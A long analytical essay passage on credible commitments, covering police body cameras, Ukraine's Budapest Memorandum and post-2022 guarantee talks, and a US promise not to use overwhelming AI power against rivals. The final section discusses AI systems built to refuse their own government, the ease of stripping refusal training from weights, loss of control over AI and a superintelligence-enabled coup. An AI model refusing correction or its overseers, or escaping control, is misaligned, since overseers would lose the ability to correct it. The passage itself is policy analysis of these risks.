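
The Washington trial is strong evidence that giving cameras to some officers in a department like that one doesn't transform policing, but weaker evidence about what happens when every officer has one. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who wore them, so they might also have been filmed. If both groups behaved better as a result, comparing them would miss the improvement. Washington's police had also been through years of reform and outside supervision before the trial, so there may have been less for cameras to correct.

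Brazil has produced some of the most encouraging results. In the southern state of Santa Catarina, Daniel Barbosa, Thiemo Fetzer and two colleagues found in 2021 that cameras reduced the use of force by about 61 percent. Officers also handcuffed and arrested fewer people, and wrote more complete reports. The effects were strongest in less serious incidents, where officers presumably have more choice about how to behave. They also varied by rank in a way that suggested junior officers were thinking of their careers, since a superior who watched the recording could hold back their promotion.

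In a 2020 systematic review of 30 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that body-worn cameras had no consistent effect on police use of force, although complaints against officers tended to fall. An average near zero can hide differences between places, and Lum and colleagues suggested that cameras might reduce force where officers had less freedom to decide when to record.

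### Who controls the recording

An officer who can switch off a body camera controls what others can see. Ariel and colleagues examined this in 2016 using data from ten trials. Compared with policing without cameras, use of force was 37 percent lower when officers followed instructions to record whole encounters, but 71 percent higher when they chose when to record.

Those figures almost certainly exaggerate the effect of the rule. Officers were not randomly assigned to follow it, and those who broke it may have been rougher to begin with. Some may also have started recording only when an encounter was turning violent, but that would be a reason to distrust recordings that start when the officer chooses.

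In 2023, Beatriz Magaloni, Vanessa Melo and Gustavo Robles published the results of a trial of police body cameras in Rocinha, a large favela in Rio de Janeiro. Most officers didn't switch their cameras on as the rules required, but officers with cameras still stopped and searched fewer people. They also did less of everything else, including answering calls for help. Like Prat's treasurer, they chose what was least likely to make them look bad, which for them meant staying away from trouble that could be filmed. When supervisors wore cameras too, officers recorded more and did more work.

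Who holds the footage matters as much as who controls when the camera records. Erik Crespo could contradict the detective who had interrogated him because the recording was on his own MP3 player. In 2020, the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident during an arrest. The officers had been wearing body cameras, but the public learned what had happened from a video that Darnella Frazier, a teenage bystander, took and posted that night. A jury later convicted Derek Chauvin, the officer who had knelt on Floyd's neck, of murder, but neither the body cameras nor the people openly filming him had stopped him.

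In October 2014, Chicago police officer Jason Van Dyke shot seventeen-year-old Laquan McDonald sixteen times. Officers reported that McDonald had threatened them with a knife, but a police car's camera had filmed him walking away from them. The city kept the video secret for thirteen months, until a judge ordered its release. Prosecutors had seen it long before, but did not charge Van Dyke with murder until the day the public saw it. The chief prosecutor, Anita Alvarez, lost her party's primary four months later.

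## Ukraine from the 1994 assurances to the invasion and after

After the public saw how Laquan McDonald had died, a court could try the officer and voters could remove the prosecutor. No court or police force can reliably hold states to account in this way. A state that learns of a powerful neighbour's plans has to defend itself, find allies or make a bargain that the neighbour will have reason to keep. Ukraine has tried all three since 1991, and scholars of international security had warned that each would be difficult.

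### Intentions and capabilities

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that want only to be safe can still frighten each other. If one state buys tanks to defend its border, its neighbour sees that the tanks could also be used to attack, and buys tanks too. Both states end up spending money without becoming safer. Scholars call this the *security dilemma*. Jervis thought it was mildest where defenders have the advantage and neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and worst where the same weapons serve both purposes and whoever attacks first gains by it.

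In his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago concluded that states have to judge one another by what they are able to do. Governments can count another state's tanks but cannot see what its leaders intend, and even a correct reading of those intentions may be out of date after the next election or coup.

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd think this is too pessimistic, because states partly choose their capabilities. A state that wants only security can buy defensive weapons or accept limits that a state bent on conquest would refuse. One of Kydd's examples is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do.

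But Gorbachev was out of office three years later, and Mearsheimer is right that no one could infer from Gorbachev's restraint what a Russian president would want in 2022. However, the divisions Gorbachev had withdrawn were gone no matter who succeeded him, so his restraint still limited Moscow's power after it had stopped being evidence of Moscow's intentions.

### What inspectors see

Restraint reassures others only if they can check it, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what the inspected state needs to hide. For example, an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

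In the model, one state may secretly arm. In each period its efforts succeed with probability λ, and everyone notices if they do. If they haven't yet succeeded, the other state detects them with probability τ. The chance of discovering cheating in any one period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 and spying alone gives a τ of 0.2, that chance is 28 percent. If inspectors raise τ to 0.9, it rises to 91 percent, which makes cheating much less attractive. But the inspecting state may also learn so much that it does better by breaking the agreement and attacking. For some pairs of states, no level of openness both deters cheating and keeps the inspected side safe.

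Coe and Vaynman argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. Other governments could not be sure that the weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Some accounts put more weight on Saddam's wish to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons, but full openness would have been dangerous for him in that case too.

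Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

### A bargain that both sides know will break

Some wars happen because one side misjudges the other, and better information might prevent them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. A war would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split satisfies both.

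They could in principle correct the mistake by talking, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. Telling the truth can also be dangerous. Fearon points out that in 1904 Japan could not persuade Russia that the Japanese army was good just by saying so, and that explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Fearon also showed that war can break out even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The whole stream is worth 1,000 today. The winner of a war takes everything for good, and a war costs each side 100. One state is growing stronger. Its chance of winning a war would be 30 percent this year and 70 percent from next year on. Both states know this, and their aims never change.

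If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = 200 to it, so the rising state will need to leave it just 20 a year. Even if the rising state offers all of this year's 100, the most it can concede today, waiting is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280. That is 320 less than attacking, so the declining state attacks.

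| | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 600 | 200 |
| Peace with no limit on the rising state | at most 280 | at least 720 |
| An enforceable deal giving the declining state 65 a year | 650 | 350 |
| Peace if the rising state's chances never exceed 34 percent | 600 | 400 |

Both states would prefer the deal in the third row to war. But a year later the rising state could take back 45 of the 65 without provoking a fight, and it would. If the declining state could read the rising state's mind, it would only confirm this. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the rising state to start a war.

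In general, the declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of victory now and later, δ is the weight on next year's income, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the whole income. Here the left side is 0.33 and the right side 0.01. Peace is possible only if the rising state's chances stop at about 34 percent.

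The rising state would therefore gain by limiting its own power. If it could cap its chances at 34 percent, it could give the declining state 96 this year and 56 a year afterwards, which is just enough to prevent an attack. It would then get 400 instead of the 200 it can expect from war. Fearon makes the same point in general terms and sees a historical parallel in the European custom of "compensation," by which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too.

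War starts very easily in this example because each side bears its losses only once. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), war permanently destroys a share *d* of whatever the two sides are dividing. If both are patient enough, a shift of Δ in the odds leads to war when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the total, the odds must shift by more than 25 percentage points. Permanent destruction seems closer to modern war, and it makes small shifts much less dangerous.

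A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin tiny islands that he seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more.

Powell adds that learning an adversary's aims can bring war closer. British ministers were unsure for years how much Hitler wanted. Just before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east that he did not "see any way of accommodating him." Knowing this helped Britain decide to resist, but it also showed ministers that no bargain was possible.

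### The Budapest Memorandum

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) puts the rest at about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for destruction. Russia would supply reactor fuel in return, and the United States would pay to dismantle the missiles and bombers.

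Ukraine also wanted protection. On 5 December 1994 its president and the leaders of Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. In it the three nuclear powers undertook to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows;
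- refrain from economic coercion aimed at controlling its decisions;
- seek immediate UN Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power;
- consult if a question arose about any of these commitments.

The memorandum's English title refers to "assurances." According to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's security centre, the United States refused to give "guarantees" because the word implied a commitment to use military force. But the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian versions use those languages' words for guarantees. None of the versions obliges anyone to fight for Ukraine, so the wording matters less than people sometimes suggest. American officials told the Ukrainians that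 the United States would act if Russia broke its word but would not send troops. They didn't discuss what it would do instead.

Ukraine received a clear statement of what three powerful states intended, but hardly anything that would stop them from changing their minds. The only promise of help covered nuclear aggression and depended on the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Each signatory could decide for itself whether it had kept its word. In March 2014, while Russian forces were seizing Crimea, Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state to which Russia had promised nothing. Ukraine called for the consultations provided for in the memorandum's last clause, but Russia stayed away. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, almost twenty years after signing it.

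### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

A working nuclear arsenal would have limited Russia's power far more than any signed assurance. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, urged Ukraine to keep one. He thought Ukraine's army could not stop a Russian attack and that no state, including the United States, would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee. He was right about the guarantee, but he also called a nuclear Ukraine inevitable, and Ukraine gave up its last warheads three years later.

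Ukraine probably had no working arsenal to keep. Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a history of the episode, found that launch orders for the missiles came from Moscow. President Leonid Kravchuk asked specialists for a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but they couldn't build one. At the time, Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that the missiles could not fly without Kravchuk's order. Retired Russian officers later told Steven Pifer, one of those diplomats, that only Ukrainians had guarded the warheads. But even by the Ukrainian account, Kravchuk had only a veto over launches that Moscow ordered, which would not have deterred Moscow.

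Ukraine might have gained full control of the weapons in time. Mearsheimer reported that it was developing its own command system and might already have had ultimate control of the bombers. James Woolsey, soon to be head of the CIA, wrote in a memo quoted in The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* that Ukraine's military industry was "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state." But Budjeryn told Arms Control Today, in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that only Russia had inherited a full nuclear fuel cycle and the means to make warheads. Ukrainian officials briefly studied what keeping some of the weapons would take and concluded that the country couldn't afford it. NTI's *Risky Business* calls what Ukraine gave up "at most, a nuclear option," which seems about right.

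Turning that option into a deterrent would have taken years, and Fearon's argument suggests that Russia would have had reason to attack before the arsenal was ready. CISAC considers a war in the 1990s quite possible and thinks Ukraine would have fought it without Western support. But Mearsheimer had already argued that Russia could never be sure of destroying every warhead. Nobody can test either claim. Budjeryn, quoted in Responsible Statecraft (2023), doubts that Ukraine "would be a country at all" if it had kept the weapons.

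Better foresight might not have helped Ukraine much either. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war. CISAC accepts that Ukraine would almost certainly have demanded firmer guarantees if it had foreseen Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022. But the United States and Britain were unwilling to give them, so the talks would have stalled.

### An essay and a published war plan

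In July 2021 Putin published an essay, *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians*, on the Kremlin's website. He wrote that the two were one people, that modern Ukraine was entirely a product of the Soviet era, and that it could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. He also wrote that Russia would never be "anti-Ukraine" and that Ukrainians would decide what their country should be.

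When it was published, the essay was weaker evidence of a coming war than it seems now, because the president might have written the same thing if he had only wanted to frighten Ukraine into concessions. But it did show that his quarrel with Ukraine went beyond its choice of allies.

That autumn American intelligence agencies learned much more, and the US government, unusually, made much of it public. In early December 2021 officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 3 February 2022 they said Russia had prepared to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that he expected Russia to invent a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings of its leaders, and then start bombing. Russian officials denied these claims. On 21 February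 Putin held a televised meeting of his own security council, and three days later Russia invaded.

The warnings gave other governments time to prepare. In January Britain flew about 2,000 light anti-tank missiles to Ukraine. The United States and its allies worked out sanctions in advance and began imposing them within days of the invasion. The weapons match the worked example at the start, in which even a party that cannot escape gains from a warning if it can prepare.

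The disclosures probably also made Russia's pretexts less believable. When separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation on 18 February, Western governments had already told reporters to expect something like it. On 2 March, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion, and five voted against. It is hard to say how much the disclosures contributed, because a full-scale invasion would have discredited most excuses anyway.

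Publishing the plan did not deter Putin. He already knew what the plan was, so publicity could change his mind only by changing the consequences he expected from the war. President Biden had threatened severe economic sanctions, but in December he had said that sending American troops to fight in Ukraine was "not on the table." The disclosures may have delayed or complicated the attack, but they did not take away Russia's ability to carry it out.

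Several governments didn't believe the warnings. French and German officials doubted that Putin would order an invasion so damaging to Russia, and many people remembered the false US claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. Ukraine began calling up reservists only in the last days before the invasion. Even accurate information about an enemy's plans is of limited use to people who distrust the source or would suffer too much by acting on it.

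### Did the prospect of an alliance provoke the war?

Weaker states usually limit a stronger one through alliances, but the stronger state may see those alliances as a threat. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) show that Boris Yeltsin signed the memorandum at the same 1994 meeting where he complained that NATO's expansion was dividing Europe again. At its 2008 Bucharest summit, NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members but set no date.

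In *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault*, Mearsheimer (2014) blamed Russia's seizure of Crimea largely on this policy. *Plan Z*, a survey of the academic debate, summarises his view that Putin was acting defensively to keep Ukraine out of Western institutions, above all NATO. In the terms of Fearon's model, Russia was the declining state if Ukraine was growing stronger with Western help. Ukraine could not bind its future governments to stay out of NATO or to leave Crimea alone, so its peaceful intentions, however visible, would not have reassured Moscow.

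This argument doesn't fit the facts very well, although it is coherent and Mearsheimer had warned as early as 1993 that extending NATO's protection to Ukraine would enrage Russia. Ukraine was officially neutral when Russia took Crimea in 2014. In February 2022, almost fourteen years after the Bucharest summit, it still had no date for joining NATO. Finland joined in 2023, more than doubling the length of NATO's land border with Russia, and Russia did not attack it. This is an imperfect test, because most of Russia's army was busy in Ukraine. Neutrality also would not have met the objections in Putin's essay, which were to Ukraine's independence from Russia and not only to its choice of allies.

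The summit declaration may still have done harm. It led Russia to expect that Ukraine would one day have powerful protectors, but gave Ukraine no protection in the meantime. In Fearon's terms, it signaled a future shift in power without changing the present odds, which gives the declining side a reason to act early.

### Security guarantees in December 2026

Almost five years into the full-scale war, Ukraine and its partners are negotiating over what should replace the assurances of 1994. A ceasefire would let Russia rebuild its army, and a Russian promise not to use it would protect Ukraine no better than the last one did. Ukraine therefore wants other states to commit to act if Russia attacks again.

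A 28-point American plan leaked in November 2025 promised Ukraine "reliable security guarantees" but would also have barred it from NATO, kept NATO troops out of the country and capped its army at 600,000. Most of those limits fell on Ukraine, the weaker party. Ukraine instead proposed a peacetime army of 800,000 and guarantees modelled on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops after a ceasefire.

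The United States now supports an "Article 5-like" arrangement but has privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases. Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*, reports that Zelensky has told allies he doesn't understand what American commitments would mean without troops or bases. Even NATO's Article 5 lets each ally decide what help is necessary, so an "Article 5-like" promise does not by itself settle who would respond to an attack or whether anyone would have to fight.

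Foreign troops would make a promise to protect Ukraine easier to believe, because Russia could hardly attack without killing some of them, and their governments would then find it much harder to stay out. Zelensky also wants the commitments in writing and in force long after Donald Trump leaves office, "preferably forever, or at least for decades." Written commitments would be clearer than what Ukraine has now, but the Budapest Memorandum was also in writing and did not prevent Russia's invasion.

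Russia rejects the measures that would protect Ukraine best. Rublev and Fenin (2026), in *Расторгнуть контакт*, an article in the Moscow newspaper *Izvestia*, write that Russia opposes foreign troops and any NATO presence in Ukraine. In Fearon's terms, a guarantee that would reliably stop the next invasion would also sharply reduce Russia's chances in any future war, which gives Russia a reason to keep fighting now. Moscow might accept a weaker guarantee, but that would give Ukraine little reason to stop fighting.

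Some American critics oppose guarantees altogether. Defense Priorities (2023), a think tank that favours military restraint, argued that the United States has too little at stake in Ukraine for anyone to believe it would fight there. The think tank accepted that a guarantee might still deter Russia somewhat, because testing the promise would be very risky. But it expected the promise to preserve a cause of the war and encourage Ukrainian leaders to take dangerous chances. The United States has refused to send troops since 2022, which supports the doubt that it would fight. It is less clear that a guarantee would make Ukraine reckless, since Ukraine would suffer first and most from another war.

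UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) cites reports that Washington wants a deal by January 2027, which would leave little time to agree on security guarantees for Ukraine. American officials want to put the guarantees in the final peace agreement, but Zelensky wants them spelled out now. On 25 November he still had no clear answer about who would defend Ukraine or how. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, have since discussed guarantees again with Ukraine, five European countries, the EU and NATO. According to Ukrinform's *Штати, Україна, Євросоюз та НАТО заявили про готовність до переговорів із Росією* (5 December), the participants said they were ready for talks with Russia.

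## A state that promises restraint before it gains overwhelming AI power

A promise not to misuse power that nobody has yet is harder to judge than the promise Ukraine wants from its allies, which is to use armies they already have. Several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Some strategists expect the first state with such AI to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in any kind of contest and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be enough.

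In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. They recommend that the United States consider offering this reassurance in its own interest, because a rival that expects to lose its independence may attack while it still can, even at the risk of nuclear war.

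The promise would also have to cover AI that companies build, because the government can buy it and rivals may see little difference between a company's AI and the state's. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

### Two reasons to doubt the promise

The United States would make its promise before the balance of power changed and would have to keep it afterwards. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, on a larger scale. A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a state once AI has multiplied its economy. Good behaviour under today's constraints is also weak evidence of how the state would behave without them.

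American intentions may also change, a possibility Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Elections and appointments replace the people who make decisions, and the prospect of dominance may change those who stay. No official has ever held this much power, so rivals have no record to judge from and may assume the worst.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

Anyone can claim to be peaceful, so a state that wants rivals to believe it may have to signal its intentions by accepting a disadvantage. Patell and Guest borrow a list of four such signals from the political scientist Kai Quek.

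| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on mobilizing troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third party |

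An example with invented numbers shows how these work in Patell and Guest's models. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only its own leaders know which. Each side would lose 20 in a war now. If there is no war, the United States gains the advantage and can trample its rival, which would then lose 100. An aggressive state would gain 60 from trampling its rival, and a restrained state nothing. If the United States leaves its rival alone, both get 0. The rival does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent, as it does at first.

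Suppose the rival will hold off only if the United States first throws away a certain sum. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would pay up to 80 because it would also gain 60 later. The aggressive state will therefore match anything a restrained state is willing to pay, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind of state it faces. Instalment costs, which the state pays over time whether or not it tramples anyone, fail for the same reason.

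Now suppose the state incurs a forfeit only if it tramples its rival. The table shows what it would do if the rival accepted a promise backed by such a forfeit. The last column describes an aggressive state that also fears being overtaken, and so loses 30 if it leaves its advantage unused.

| Forfeit | Restrained state | Aggressive state | Aggressive state that fears being overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
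| 30 | Keeps the promise (0) | Breaks it (30) | Breaks it (30) |
| 70 | Keeps the promise (0) | Keeps it (0) | Breaks it (−10) |
| 100 | Keeps the promise (0) | Keeps it (0) | Refuses to promise, so the rival attacks (−20) |

In the middle column, any forfeit above 60 makes trampling unprofitable. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it. The rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it is safe because the forfeit works as a limit on power.

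The forfeit reveals the state's intentions only in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. There, the aggressive state would lose 30 by keeping its promise and 40 by breaking it, so it prefers a war in which it would lose 20. The rival learns that the state is aggressive but has to fight it. The rival would have been better off facing a state that it could not identify as aggressive but that had too much to lose by breaking its promise.

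The threat of a damaged reputation is unlikely to be enough on its own to make a state keep its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a state in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since leaders might prefer a prosperous and admired country to a tyrannical empire, but they doubt this would be enough.

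They also calculate that, with the numbers above, the rival should attack if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive before it gains the advantage. This assumes that a state that turned aggressive would break its promise. In their simplest model, however, a forfeit large enough to stop an aggressive state would also stop one that became aggressive later. Changing intentions are therefore most dangerous when the rival relies on evidence of good character, or when the gains from trampling have outgrown the forfeit.

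### Borrowing on the worst borrower's terms

A state might be more firmly bound to its promises than outsiders can tell. Perhaps its generals would refuse an illegal order. An economic model in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) suggests that such hidden reliability may bring no benefit. The model covers people who offer contracts they may later break, such as borrowers who may default. It isn't about states or AI, but it addresses the same problem of reliability that others can't see.

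In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. If she defaults, a court gives him her assets, but only she knows what they are worth. She gets two dollars from each dollar she borrows, before repayment, while lending becomes steadily more costly for him as the loan grows. If we read Li's numbers as millions of dollars, a borrower known to own at least $750,000 offers 50 percent interest, borrows $500,000 and gains $250,000 after repayment. A borrower known to own only $100,000 would default on that loan. The most she can credibly offer is about 9 percent, so she borrows about $92,000 and gains about $83,000.

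Suppose the investor cannot see what each borrower owns but knows that 80 percent of them are rich. One might expect a compromise in which everyone offers 50 percent and he lends each borrower $200,000. The rich would repay $300,000 and gain $100,000, while the poor would default, lose their $100,000 of assets and still gain a net $300,000.

The compromise doesn't last, because a rich borrower can do better by offering slightly less than 20 percent. An investor who was sure of repayment would still lend her almost $200,000, and she would gain about $160,000. A borrower who plans to default doesn't care about the interest rate, only about the size of the loan. This offer would get her a slightly smaller loan, so she has no reason to make it. The investor should therefore infer that whoever makes it will repay.

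Li proves that every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others default on the same contract breaks down in this way. In the only arrangement that survives, everyone borrows on the poorest borrower's terms, at about 9 percent. The investor can always suspect that a bolder offer comes from the poorest borrower, who would gain the most from being believed. Public information helps only if it rules out the worst possibility. A borrower with a credit rating, for instance, gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower with the same rating.

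By analogy, a superpower would gain little from improving its rivals' average opinion of it, and more from ruling out its worst possible behaviour. The analogy is limited because Li's result concerns a single contract and depends on a standard but debatable rule about how people interpret unexpected offers. Earlier models of repeated relationships reach the opposite conclusion, as Li notes. Superpowers do deal with each other repeatedly, but here a rival mainly fears that one of them will become powerful enough that it no longer has to.

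### Making trampling impossible

A *foreclosure guarantee*, as Patell and Guest call it, would rule out the worst case completely. The United States would act now so that it could not trample its rivals later, whatever its leaders came to want. It could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when the government asks.

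Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would also need proof that the systems would refuse. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The United States would therefore have to show that a model was safe when inspectors saw it and that nobody had altered it since. It would also have to show that it had no secret AI systems, which might mean letting foreigners track large amounts of computing power throughout the country.

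Even an AI system that never helped with weapons might invent something that people could turn into a weapon. Preventing this would mean keeping AI out of much useful research. AI systems also help to build their successors, so each would have to refuse to work on a new system that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that passing on the guarantee this way could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. It would also make AI systems harder to correct, which developers may need to do to prevent accidents.

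A state could also limit what its weapons can do. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would want to fool these weapons, the owner by simulating an attack and its enemies by disguising a real one. A missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its location. But restricted weapons would reassure nobody unless they made up a large part of the arsenal and rivals could check that the United States was not also building unrestricted ones.

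### What the United States could do now

Since no single measure is likely to be enough, Patell and Guest suggest combining several, including diplomacy. A state gives up nothing by offering private assurances, but regular talks would let the United States renew its promise under each new government and find out whether others believed it.

The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Officials might find a way around such a rule, but they would face more resistance if changes to the specifications had to be public and auditors checked every system that no longer had the rule.

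Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state. The law would need to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill would not cover such an attack, because it applied only to combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or seem likely to last, more than a week. Congress could also end the exemptions that let the Pentagon tell only a few legislators about its most secret weapons programmes. However, special rules for AI weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were close, and so increase the fear the rules were meant to reduce.

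Domestic institutions might not be able to enforce the promise. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the few people controlling a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too. Congress could hardly hold them to the promise if they could carry out a coup.

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include an escrow scheme, a reducible cost in which the United States would give valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. One solution is to keep a large number of AI chips permanently in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them.

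A deposit small enough for American politicians to accept might be too small to deter an aggressive government, especially once AI had made the country much richer. Patell and Guest consider using historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take the deposit back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked. In their model, a state that pays the deposit also loses it if the rival attacks anyway, so even a restrained government would be taking a risk. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

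### How much reassurance a rival needs

The task is easier if the rival doubts that the state will gain the advantage. In the example, a rival that is sure the United States will gain it attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it. It will then tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that the United States would use the advantage against it (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2). Modest measures that lowered that chance from 70 to 45 percent would prevent the attack without coming close to proving that American intentions were good.

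A promise may also only need to last until the rival catches up. Patell and Guest reasonably conclude that partial reassurance could be enough. Li's result doesn't contradict this, because the rival's doubts about the technology don't depend on what the United States offers. But those doubts would fade as the technology advanced, so the United States would need to make a stronger promise at the same time as it became more able to break one.

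Rivals have good reasons for doubt. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, disable the networks that control them or shoot down the surviving missiles.

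Submarines make a disarming first strike especially difficult. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and navies can use decoys or jam sensors. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine at once. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would leave Russia or China able to do unacceptable damage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that the United States did not try to conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons.

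Both accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading state could then build enough hardware to make a disarming strike realistic before others could respond. Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first US Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century.

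Some models are built on the assumption that the critics are wrong. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the losers of the AI race have no second strike, so fear of retaliation does not restrain the winner. If the critics are right, rivals already have better protection than any American promise, because their submarines will deter the United States whatever it intends. But a government that wrongly believed its submarines were about to become useless might still start a war, so rivals' beliefs about AI matter as much as its actual capabilities.

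### Agreeing not to build it, or keeping a balance

A promise of restraint would be unnecessary if no state gained overwhelming AI power. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to develop superintelligence. They argue that a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI and the end of democracy in the winning country, so no sensible state would want to race if others held back.

In the paper's example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. But if racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in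 two, and if it were worth more than 10, both would race. The argument therefore works only if leaders on both sides agree that winning would be almost as bad as losing.

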